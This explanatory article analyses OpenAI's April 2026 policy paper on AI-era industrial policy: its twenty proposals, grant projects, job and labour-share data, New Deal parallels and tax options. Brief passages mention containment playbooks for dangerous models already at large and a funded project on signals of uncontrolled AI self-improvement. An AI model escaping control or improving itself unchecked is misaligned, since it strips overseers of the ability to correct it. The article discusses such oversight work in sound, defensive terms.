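# Sam Altman's April 2026 blueprint for regulating AI, taxing it and sharing its wealth

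## What OpenAI published in April 2026

On Monday, 6 April 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First*, a 13-page policy paper. It contains twenty ideas for preparing government and the economy for AI systems that outperform the most capable people. They include taxes on the returns from AI, a publicly owned investment fund that pays citizens, a safety net that expands when jobs disappear, outside audits of the most advanced models, and emergency plans for dangerous models that can't easily be recalled. Axios, a US news outlet, called the paper a blueprint, though it gives almost no figures for its proposals.

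OpenAI published the paper under the heading of global affairs, the part of the company that deals with governments. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a newsletter issue from the same day, credits the ideas to the company's policy and research teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and co-founder, presented them to the public. The company scheduled Altman, its "chief futurist" Joshua Achiam and the researcher Adrien Ecoffet to give a talk that afternoon.

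Altman had already given Axios a half-hour interview, in which he also warned of cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. Allen and VandeHei (2026) built that morning's column, *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*, around the interview and named six of the document's twenty ideas as the most provocative: the fund, "robot taxes", a four-day week, a "right to AI", containment playbooks and the automatic safety net. They judged the document "as much corporate strategy as policy paper". They also disclosed that OpenAI has a licensing agreement with Axios and helps fund its expansion into local news. The Wall Street Journal carried the story the same morning, according to Forrest and Caravello's *Superintelligence Status Report*, a podcast episode from the law firm Paul, Weiss. A magazine profile of Altman also appeared that day.

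### Terms and argument

OpenAI's opening paragraph, which Patheos' *OpenAI’s Proposed “Industrial Policy”* reprints, defines superintelligence as AI that can outdo the most capable people "even when they are assisted by AI". Forrest and Caravello noticed that the last few words are new. Earlier definitions compared machines with people working alone, whereas the standard now rises with every better model people can use. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) noted that no such software existed at the time. OpenAI wrote that a transition toward superintelligence was beginning and that no one knows exactly how it will unfold.

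Industrial policy usually means government action to steer the growth of particular industries. OpenAI uses the term much more broadly. Its "toolbox" of research funding, workforce development, market-shaping tools and targeted regulation is familiar, but its proposals also cover capital gains tax and childcare. Forrest and Caravello admired the paper, but both said they were unsure what it means to align public and private activity with this toolbox. OpenAI does describe an order of work, in which nongovernmental institutions would try out ideas and measure the results before governments expanded the successful ones through procurement, regulation and investment.

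OpenAI uses "social contract" to mean the protections people have in a given economy and what they expect of government and employers. It gives labor protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider access to education as examples.

OpenAI begins with the pace of AI progress. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that the most capable systems have gone from doing tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and that OpenAI expects them to handle projects that take months if progress continues. The company then turns to history, in a passage that Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes at length. OpenAI writes that earlier technological transitions eventually made societies richer, but that they caused real dislocation along the way and "required proactive political choices" before growth gave ordinary people security. After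 industrialization, those choices came in the Progressive Era and the New Deal.

OpenAI grants that "in normal times" the case for leaving markets alone is strong, and it calls capitalism imperfect but effective. It argues that industrial policy has a part to play when new technologies create opportunities and risks that existing institutions cannot manage. It considers superintelligence such a technology, and concludes that the transition needs new institutions and "an even more ambitious form of industrial policy" than industrialization required.

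Much depends on whether these are abnormal times. Crews (2026), in *Welcome to the Machine*, a hostile reading from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, rejects both the blueprint's history and its economics. In Crews's view, federal regulation made electricity, aviation and communications brittle, and government pushed market forces aside before anyone could find them insufficient. The merits of some proposals, such as benefits that follow workers from job to job and a faster-growing electricity grid, don't depend on whether Crews is right about the premise or whether superintelligence ever comes.

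OpenAI sets out principles between the argument and the proposals. Under "share prosperity broadly" it asks for rising living standards and says that AI will have failed if only a few people control it and benefit from it. Under "mitigate risks" it calls for institutions and technical safeguards that grow with the capability of the systems, and for regulation that does not "entrench incumbents". It qualifies the last principle, "democratize access and agency", by saying that some systems may need controls for safety and that people should be able to take part in the economy without access to the most powerful models, so its "right to AI" is a right to a useful, affordable baseline.

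### The twenty proposals

OpenAI divides its ideas into two groups, eleven for "an open economy" and nine for "a resilient society". The table follows OpenAI's list, with details from The Decoder and Crews. OpenAI words nearly every idea as a command without saying who should carry it out ("Give workers formal input"), so the last column lists who would need to act. In several rows this is an inference.

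| Proposal | What it asks | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| **Open economy** | | |
| 1. Worker voice | Give workers a formal say in how AI enters the workplace, starting with dangerous or repetitive tasks | Employers |
| 2. AI-first entrepreneurs | Offer "startup-in-a-box" packages: micro-grants, model contracts, shared infrastructure | Funders, with worker organizations as go-betweens |
| 3. Right to AI | Make a baseline of AI capability and training widely available, free or at low cost | Governments and AI companies |
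| 4. Modernize the tax base | Shift taxes toward capital gains, AI-driven corporate returns and automated labor; reward firms that keep and train workers | Legislators |
| 5. Public wealth fund | Give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and possibly direct payments | Policymakers and AI companies together |
| 6. Grid expansion | Build power lines faster through public-private partnerships; make data centers pay for their own energy | Governments, energy investors, data center operators |
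| 7. Efficiency dividends | Turn productivity gains into better benefits or shorter hours, with trials of a 32-hour week at full pay | Employers and unions |
| 8. Adaptive safety nets | Make existing programs work at scale; add cash, training and wage insurance when disruption passes a threshold | Policymakers |
| 9. Portable benefits | Let healthcare, retirement savings and training follow workers across jobs | Governments and employers |
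| 10. Human-centered work | Expand jobs in care, education and community services; support family caregivers directly | Governments |
| 11. Scientific discovery | Build a distributed network of AI-enabled laboratories | Public funders, universities, community colleges, hospitals |
| **Resilient society** | | |
| 12. Safety systems | Develop tools and markets that detect and prevent misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology | Governments, developers, insurers |
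| 13. AI trust stack | Let people verify where AI content and actions came from without blanket surveillance | Developers and standards bodies |
| 14. Auditing regimes | Set standards, build up a network of auditors and prepare for audits before and after release of the riskiest models | Governments, auditors, leading developers |
| 15. Containment playbooks | Agree in advance how to limit harm from dangerous systems already at large | Developers and governments |
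| 16. Mission-aligned governance | Adopt structures with public-interest duties, commit to charitable giving and guard against insider capture | Leading AI companies |
| 17. Guardrails for government use | Set legal and technical limits on official uses of AI; update freedom-of-information rules | Legislators and agencies |
| 18. Public input | Publish specifications of how models should behave and gather representative views on them | Developers and governments |
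| 19. Incident reporting | Share failures, misuse and near-misses with a designated authority | AI companies |
| 20. International network | Link national AI institutes for joint evaluations, information sharing and crisis response | National governments |

Most of these rows involve action by governments. Duties on AI developers appear mainly in the second half, and OpenAI limits their scope. For instance, the audit requirements would apply "only to a small number of companies and the most advanced models".

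### What OpenAI left open

No legislator could introduce any of this as it stands. OpenAI provides no bill language, tax rates or size for the wealth fund, and says only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to seed the fund. It suggests statistics to watch for the automatic safety net, but not the levels at which help would start or stop. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* mentions unemployment rates and indicators of displacement by region or industry. None of the twenty entries settles who is legally liable when an AI system causes harm. The Decoder singled out working hours as the area where the paper gets specific.

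OpenAI commits to very little in the paper. It calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine, challenge or choose among them. It does not disclose its own tax position or say what it would pay into the fund. In *OpenAI's warning*, Axios' video of the interview, Mike Allen introduced the paper as "a very ambitious new agenda", and Altman immediately objected that agenda was "too strong of a word". He said that some of the ideas would be good and some bad, and that the decision was "not up to us".

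That modesty is reasonable in a discussion paper, but it also means that nobody can use this text to hold OpenAI to a particular tax or audit rule. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda*, which followed in June, is a more formal statement of its positions. It lists "policy priorities" and refers to policies the company supports.

The April 2026 blueprint is easily confused with an earlier OpenAI paper, the "Economic Blueprint" *AI in America*, published in January 2025. American competitiveness was a central concern of the earlier paper. It suggested that the government could develop standards and safeguards and get other countries to recognize them on behalf of US firms. It also wanted officials to share their expertise on protecting trade secrets and on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and to help companies use classified computing clusters to test the security of their models. Most of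 these proposals asked the government to help AI companies. The 2026 blueprint still asked for public help with energy and research, but it also proposed higher taxes on capital and a fund that would share AI's gains with every citizen.

### Responses, a workshop and grants

OpenAI's firmest promises in the April release are about discussing the release itself. On the accompanying web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI promised to collect comments by email and hold discussions at a new Washington office from May. It also promised fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in API credits, which pay for use of its models through other software.

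By 9 June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox. It is not quite clear what these responses were. The June notice mentions them together with the inbox, but in its August announcement of the grants OpenAI said that more than 400 people and organizations had answered its call for proposals, which stayed open until 28 June. Neither text summarizes what the respondents thought of the ideas.

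OpenAI planned its Washington office, which it calls the Workshop, before it published the blueprint. In July 2025, *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals* (Albergotti, 2025) described plans for an office that would be both a hub for the company's policy work and a showroom for its products. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Albergotti that the technology was "our best lobbyist". Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom for Power Brokers* (2026) describes the finished floor plan, with space for events and stations where policymakers can try the tools. The office was in use by 12 May, when Lehane gave an interview there for Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). He compared sharing AI wealth to the way Alaska shares oil and gas revenue with its residents.

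OpenAI awarded the grants on the scale it had promised. The rules in its *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required applicants to name a proposal from the blueprint that they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge", so critical work was eligible. On 17 August, OpenAI announced 14 winners in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). They share $1 million in cash, about $71,000 each on average, and up to $1 million in credits. Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum.

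Several of the projects directly address the gaps in the April text. The Tax Foundation is modeling how AI could change the shares of tax revenue that come from labor income, profits and capital gains, and will compare ways of taxing them. A joint commission of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute is linking measurable signs of job disruption to policy responses prepared in advance. The Progressive Policy Institute is designing portable benefits and a "livelihood insurance" that would pay out when a whole occupation changes. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology are working out which signals should count as uncontrolled self-improvement by an AI system, and who should respond.

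In one of the projects, a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore is building AI agents that simulate how households would react to cash handouts before a government pays them. According to Koh (2026), in *NTU team’s AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI*, the team uses the spending records of 1.5 million South Koreans and plans to check the simulations against what people did under earlier policies.

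All 14 projects run for six months, and OpenAI will report the results in 2027. Nine concern the open economy and five the resilient society. Judging by the published summaries, none tests a shorter working week, and none is devoted to audits of the most advanced models or to the corporate governance of AI companies, two of the proposals that would bind OpenAI most directly.

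## Deciding whether AI calls for a new social contract

OpenAI's case for sweeping reform depends on a forecast. In its April newsletter OpenAI wrote that society was entering "a new phase of economic and social organization", and on the blueprint's web page OpenAI added that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". A legislator can't check a claim of that size directly, but can check the three smaller ones it rests on:

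1. Very capable AI is near.
2. It will move income from workers to the owners of capital.
3. Existing institutions will adapt too slowly to cope.

Any one of these assumptions could be wrong even if the others are right. Very capable AI could arrive soon and still raise most people's wages, as earlier technologies eventually did. It could also shift income so gradually that ordinary changes to tax and welfare law keep up.

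### How soon AI arrives and how fast it spreads

Altman told Axios in April that OpenAI was so close to AGI that "the precise definition matters". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level ability across most mental work. He said scientists were already making small discoveries with existing models, and he expected some to credit the next generation with the most important discovery of their careers. He also conceded that society may take much longer to adapt than OpenAI expects, even if the technology stays on course, which matters a good deal to lawmakers.

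Five months earlier OpenAI had put more weight on that slower pace. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) it predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but it expected daily life to "feel surprisingly constant". It said the "socioeconomic contract" might have to change, whereas the blueprint assumes a new one is needed. The technical forecast proved too cautious, because by autumn 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but the forecast about daily life has held up better.

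Progress in mathematics led Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, to shorten his forecast. He had put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). These forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, because minimal AGI is a much lower bar than automating all work.

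In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. Figures from France fit that view. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, 67% of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of the year, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains. In the same survey, 38% of firms named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using it more. Economists disagree about how large the gains will be. Fortune (2026) reports that models built by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, give far lower productivity estimates than those of Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford.

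The evidence that very capable AI is near is strong enough to justify planning for it, even for someone who finds Erdil's date more likely than Legg's. Big programs take years to set up. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, but retirees didn't receive their first monthly checks until 1940.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP. The study followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, using ratings generated with GPT-4, and compared their employment trends since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

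Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Had the exposed group kept pace, its employment would be 1.10 times its 2022 level. It is 0.89 times that level, or 19% lower than it would have been. This gap is the study's headline figure. It is not the share of young people who lost their jobs, because almost half of it comes from growth in the other occupations and most of the adjustment came through reduced hiring. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose about 6%, and the researchers found no sign of widespread displacement.

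This kind of comparison can't establish that AI caused the gap, because anything else that affected the same occupations at the same time would produce the same pattern. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research suggesting that remote work, for example, weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The gap remained when they controlled for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates, and when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. It was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and absent where they use it mainly as an aid.

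Other checks were less favorable. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and the ADP sample shows a larger gap than national surveys do. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. They call their findings descriptive and say they can't yet establish the cause. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can say how much.

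French researchers found a similar pattern in different data, which tracked when permanent contracts began and ended. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported the results in *Generative AI*, a study published by the Banque de France in October 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the team used a language model to rate how well AI could perform the tasks in France's official register of occupations. From November 2022 to March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Employers now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year in the exposed occupations. The gap narrows with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

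Yet young people in exposed occupations also left permanent jobs less often, with departures down 23% compared with 6% elsewhere. Banque de France's *Generative AI* page also reports that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. If those firms were replacing staff with software on any scale, their headcount should have fallen behind. The figures suggest that people are keeping their jobs and few openings are appearing for newcomers. Some of the fall in hiring may result from the fall in departures.

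Statistics Canada was more skeptical, as MoneySense reports in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation. France's 7.5% fall in the least exposed occupations also points to other causes, since AI can account for at most the difference between the groups. In Sweden, however, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a study that attributes part of young people's difficulty to AI, especially for software developers and customer service staff.

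Company announcements are weaker evidence. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that employers attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with well over a million US layoffs and discharges in a normal month. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI when it did play a part. The count also leaves out jobs that firms decided not to advertise, and the Stanford team found that most of the change came from reduced hiring. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centers were 319,000 above trend.

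The latest national figures can't settle the matter either. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. One economist quoted in the article called the report "awesomely strong", while another called it "shockingly weak". The monthly job count has a margin of error of more than 100,000, and it doesn't group workers by exposure to AI. Leisure and hospitality, which isn't an obvious place for language models to replace people, lost 31,000 jobs. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation.

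In June the French Treasury concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) that researchers could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms' adoption of it was still modest. That conclusion still stands. There has been no mass unemployment from AI, but there is fairly consistent evidence that first jobs in occupations exposed to it have become harder to get.

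### Labor's share of income

Labor's share, which is total pay divided by total output, is a more direct test than job counts of the claim that AI will move income to owners. It equals hourly pay divided by output per hour, so it falls whenever productivity grows faster than hourly pay, even if nobody loses a job.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor's share of income in nonfarm businesses at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The share was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. But much of the decline came in the decade after 2000, long before ChatGPT. Economists have variously blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, dominant firms and older kinds of automation.

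More recent data also suggest that labor's share is falling. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought less. An economist at BNP Paribas said in the same article that productivity growth was making up for slow job growth. Rising output per hour and falling real pay would push labor's share down further. But inflation explains at least some of the fall in real pay, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI-exposed occupations had adjusted mainly through employment, with little change in base pay.

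A large shift from wages to profits would benefit few people directly, because the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of equities, according to Gardels. Altman told Axios that even a senior Republican, whom he did not name, feared AI would give capital too much leverage over labor. That is still a prediction, though a reasonable one, and the case for it would be much stronger if labor's share of income began to fall faster, particularly in the industries that use AI most.

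### The Progressive Era and the New Deal

OpenAI's historical comparison is relevant to the remaining premise, that institutions adapt too slowly. The reforms it admires took about half a century, from the first federal antitrust law in 1890 to the first lasting national minimum wage in 1938.

| Year | Reform | Pressure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Federal food and drug safety laws | Journalists' exposés, above all of meatpacking |
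| 1911–1920 | Workers' compensation for injuries in more than forty states | Industrial accidents and costly lawsuits |
| 1913 | Constitutional amendment allowing a federal income tax | Farmers and workers who bore the cost of tariffs |
| 1933 | Federal insurance of bank deposits | Thousands of bank failures |
| 1935 | Wagner Act, protecting unions and collective bargaining | A wave of strikes in 1934 |
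| 1935 | Social Security Act, with old-age pensions and unemployment insurance | Mass poverty and a popular movement for pensions |
| 1938 | Fair Labor Standards Act, with a minimum wage, overtime pay and child labor limits | Unions, and President Franklin Roosevelt's landslide re-election in 1936 |

Child labor law shows how slow the process could be. Congress restricted child labor in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck down that law in 1918 and a second one in 1922, and an effective national ban came only in 1938. If AI changes the economy within a decade or so, legislators won't have that long. This history is the best historical support for OpenAI's argument, and some economists also worry about time. In July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call to prepare for AI's economic effects, titled "We Must Act Now".

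The comparison is weaker on why Congress acted. In 1933 about a quarter of the American workforce was unemployed, compared with 4.0% in November 2026. Voters had just given Roosevelt's party large majorities in both houses, and union membership roughly tripled over the rest of the decade. OpenAI is asking for reforms on a similar scale before anything like that has happened.

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, an essay published the same day as the blueprint, argues that employers never offered these reforms and that workers had to force them. It recalls the nineteen unarmed miners whom police shot dead at Lattimer, Pennsylvania, in 1897, the 146 garment workers who died behind locked exits in the Triangle factory fire of 1911, and the some ten thousand armed miners who fought for days at Blair Mountain, West Virginia, in 1921. The essay says that OpenAI would have been "the target" in this history,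 and that workshops and API credits are no substitute for organized power. It also points out that the blueprint offers workers a formal voice but doesn't mention collective bargaining.

The objection is mostly right about labor law. Employers fought the Wagner Act in Congress and then in the courts until they lost in 1937. But violence alone doesn't explain the timing. The miners lost at Blair Mountain, and unions declined through the 1920s. One of the essay's examples, the killing of ten strikers at Republic Steel in 1937, came almost two years after the Wagner Act. Economic collapse and elections brought about the law after decades of strikes had failed to. Businesses also supported some reforms that suited them. The National Association of Manufacturers backed workers' compensation, which replaced unpredictable lawsuits with insurance, and executives from General Electric and Eastman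 Kodak sat on the council that advised on Social Security. So an offer from industry can be worth taking, especially when the reform also solves a problem for the firms proposing it.

Crews wishes the reforms had never happened. He argues that they entrenched bureaucracy and distorted markets, that their burdens persist in a $7 trillion federal budget, and that each round of intervention makes it easier for government to grow at the next shock. He also doubts that supposedly temporary programs ever phase out. Serious evidence supports part of his argument. The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argued in 2004 that one New Deal policy, which let industries fix prices if they also raised wages, prolonged the Depression by years.

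But Cole and Ohanian criticized collusion that the government had approved. Their argument doesn't count against deposit insurance, which helped end a long series of bank panics. Temporary programs have also ended, as the Works Progress Administration did in 1943 when war production made it unnecessary. At its peak, it had given public jobs to more than three million people. Crews's warning applies best to the parts of the blueprint that would have government and the largest AI companies plan together, and much less to insurance for people who lose their jobs.

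### Which measures depend on the premises

Several of the blueprint's proposals, including portable benefits and a bigger electricity grid, would be worth passing even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. An unemployment system that pays quickly would help in any recession. Legal limits on how officials use AI would apply to systems that agencies already have. Childcare and eldercare need workers whether or not AI displaces office workers.

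Audits, containment playbooks and cooperation between national AI institutes depend only on the premise about capability. A legislator who thinks AI will create as many jobs as it destroys could still want them, since a model that helps someone design a pathogen is dangerous whatever happens to employment. The premise about capability also has the best evidence behind it, so of the measures that depend on AI's progress, these have the strongest case for early attention.

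The automatic safety net is a hedge that costs little if disruption never reaches the threshold. But the choice of statistic matters, because a trigger based on the national unemployment rate would have missed the 19% gap among young workers.

The case for the largest economic proposals depends on a large shift of income from workers to owners. These proposals are to tax capital more and wages less to replace lost payroll-tax revenue, to tax automated labor, and to create a wealth fund big enough to matter to household budgets. If income doesn't shift, higher taxes on capital could discourage investment to solve a problem that never arose. If it shifts quickly, a legislature that waited for proof would be designing a new tax system while its revenue was falling. A legislature could draft the rules and collect the data now, then let tax rates and fund contributions rise only if labor's share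 of income keeps falling.

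## Moving taxes from wages to capital and automated work

OpenAI begins its case for a new tax system by predicting that AI will increase profits and capital gains while people earn less from work. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* quotes its warning that this "could erode the tax base" that supports Social Security, Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes), SNAP (food aid) and housing assistance. But of these four programs, payroll taxes fund only Social Security.

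### Which programs depend on payroll taxes

In 2026 employers and employees each pay 6.2% of wages up to $184,500 toward Social Security. Each also pays 1.45% of all wages toward Medicare, the health program for people over 65. Payroll taxes supplied about 91% of Social Security's income in 2024 and nearly nine-tenths of the income of Medicare's hospital insurance fund. General revenue, mainly from income and corporate taxes and borrowing, funds SNAP benefits, housing assistance and about two-thirds of Medicaid. States pay the rest of Medicaid.

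A fall in wages would still hurt the other three programs, because individual income tax brings in about half of federal revenue and most of the income it taxes is wages. But Congress can fund those programs from any tax or by borrowing, while Social Security can spend only what its trust funds hold. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, expected Social Security's retirement fund to run out by 2032, according to InvestmentNews. After that, Social Security could pay only about three-quarters of promised benefits. Medicare's trustees projected in their 2025 report that its hospital fund would run out in 2033.

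Those dates reflect an aging population rather than AI, though any further loss of payroll tax would bring them closer. Social Security and Medicare's hospital insurance are therefore the programs most exposed to automation, but OpenAI's examples don't include the hospital insurance.

### What happens when AI replaces one job

Suppose a company pays an unmarried worker without children $60,000 a year. It then replaces that worker with AI services that cost $10,000 a year, and its sales stay the same.

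On a $60,000 salary, the employer and the worker each pay $4,590 in payroll taxes. The worker also owes $5,020 in federal income tax after the 2026 standard deduction of $16,100. The job costs the employer $64,590, so automating it for $10,000 raises profit by $54,590, on which the company pays 21% tax.

| Federal tax | Where the money goes | With the worker | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security payroll tax | Social Security trust funds | $7,440 | $0 |
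| Medicare payroll tax | Hospital insurance trust fund | $1,740 | $0 |
| Worker's income tax | General revenue | $5,020 | $0 |
| Corporate tax on the extra profit | General revenue | $0 | $11,464 |
| **Total** | | **$14,200** | **$11,464** |

Federal revenue falls by $2,736, or 19%, because the trust funds lose $9,180 while general revenue gains only $6,444. No current law would send that gain to Social Security. Congress would have to write a transfer from general revenue into the bill, as it did when it cut the payroll tax in 2011 and 2012.

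The government may not collect the $11,464 either. If the employer is losing money, the saving only reduces its loss, and it owes no corporate tax that year. A foreign-owned employer might shift the profit abroad by paying license fees to an affiliate in a low-tax country, and the United States could then get nothing. An American company that books the profit in a foreign subsidiary generally owes at most 12.6%, or $6,878. If competitors automate too, prices may fall until the extra profit disappears. Customers would then gain, but the United States has no general federal sales tax to collect part of that gain.

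Other assumptions make the example overstate the lost tax revenue. If the company pays out its remaining profit as dividends, a top-bracket shareholder owes up to 23.8% on them, which could more than replace that revenue. However, pension funds, charities and foreigners hold a large part of US shares and pay little or no US tax on dividends. The AI supplier may also pay tax on its profit from the $10,000. Above all, the worker may find another job. If it pays $60,000, the government collects the original $14,200 again in addition to the corporate tax, so the budget depends more on what happens to displaced workers than on the corporate tax rate.

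### Whether total revenue would fall

Economic growth could outweigh losses like these. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that favors rapid adoption of technology, calculated that labor's share of income would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year to cut total tax revenue, and that growth would make up the loss a year later. For revenue to stay below its starting level for a decade, labor's share would have to fall to roughly 21%, which ITIF considers close to implausible. But keeping revenue at its starting level is a low bar, because revenue has to keep up with what the government has promised to spend, and Social Security benefits for new retirees rise with wages.

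Economists also disagree about whether labor's share is falling now. The government series that hit a record low in 2025 measures pay as a share of total output. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, prefers net income, which excludes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and finds labor's share near its historical average. Both findings can be right if companies spend more of their output on replacing software and machines that wear out quickly. The net measure better shows who is getting richer, but neither measure matches what the government taxes.

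*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from CBO's projection that federal debt will climb from 101% to 175% of GDP in thirty years. In its mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. Debt then ends up 39 percentage points of GDP lower than CBO projects. Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, which Congress may not allow.

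In their harshest scenario, productivity grows faster still, unemployment rises by two percentage points, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of households. Debt ends up 49 points of GDP lower. It would be 94 points lower if the same households received the gains as a mixture of wages and capital income. The 45-point difference arises because these households pay an average tax rate of 25.9%, while Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of only about 15% on AI's capital income, after allowing for generous write-offs on new investment, untaxed capital gains and some evasion.

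Harris, Overcash and Mehrotra are less optimistic, finding that side effects of AI could cancel more than half the budget benefit of faster productivity growth. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, put the benefit before those side effects at $2.2 trillion by 2036.

The outlook is worse for European welfare states. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modeled all 27 EU countries, where governments tax labor more heavily than capital. When income moves from wages to capital, a government loses the difference between the two tax rates. In their main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, yet the deficit grows by nearly 1% of value added if health care, education and other public services expand with demand. If governments freeze the amount of services instead, the deficit shrinks by 1.5%. Foreign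 ownership of the new capital worsens the deficit, which can then rise even with services frozen. This result is especially relevant to countries that buy their AI from American companies.

Elmendorf, who once ran the Congressional Budget Office, told The Center Square in July that he had seen no sign of Congress dealing with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

### The options and their loopholes

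OpenAI suggests higher taxes on top capital gains and corporate income, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" and taxes related to automated labor (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). Other proposals would tax computing power or tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process and generate.

| Tax | Base | Who pays | Ways around it | What the law must define |
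|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top capital gains | The rise in an asset's value, usually at sale | Wealthy investors and founders | Holding assets until death; borrowing against them | The income threshold; whether death or a loan counts as a sale |
| Corporate income | Profit after wages, interest and equipment | Companies, and through them shareholders and some workers | Booking profit abroad; borrowing more | Where profit arises; which costs to deduct, and when |
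| Sustained AI returns | Profit above a normal return | A few very profitable companies | Relabeling profit as unrelated to AI | A normal return; the number of years; the treatment of losses |
| Automated labor | Work that machines or software do in place of people | Employers that automate | Buying the service from a firm that never employed people to do it | Automation; how many workers a system replaces |
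| Computing power | Chips, or hours of computing time | Data center operators or their customers | Moving abroad; building private data centers | Which computing counts as AI |
| AI usage | Tokens, or the price of an AI service | Users, with the provider collecting the tax | Running AI models in-house | A token; business and personal use |

**Capital gains.** Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) points out that the top federal rate is 20%, compared with 37% for wages. Many high earners pay another 3.8% on investment income. But investors owe nothing until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs never owe capital gains tax on the increase in value up to that point. For this reason, Dynan and colleagues assume an effective rate of only 9% for the richest fifth of households. Raising the rate alone gives people a stronger reason not to sell. The Penn Wharton Budget Model,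 a research group, estimated in 2021 that a top rate of 39.6% would lose $33 billion over ten years, but would raise $113 billion if the exemption at death were also removed. A bill should therefore address the exemption before raising the rate.

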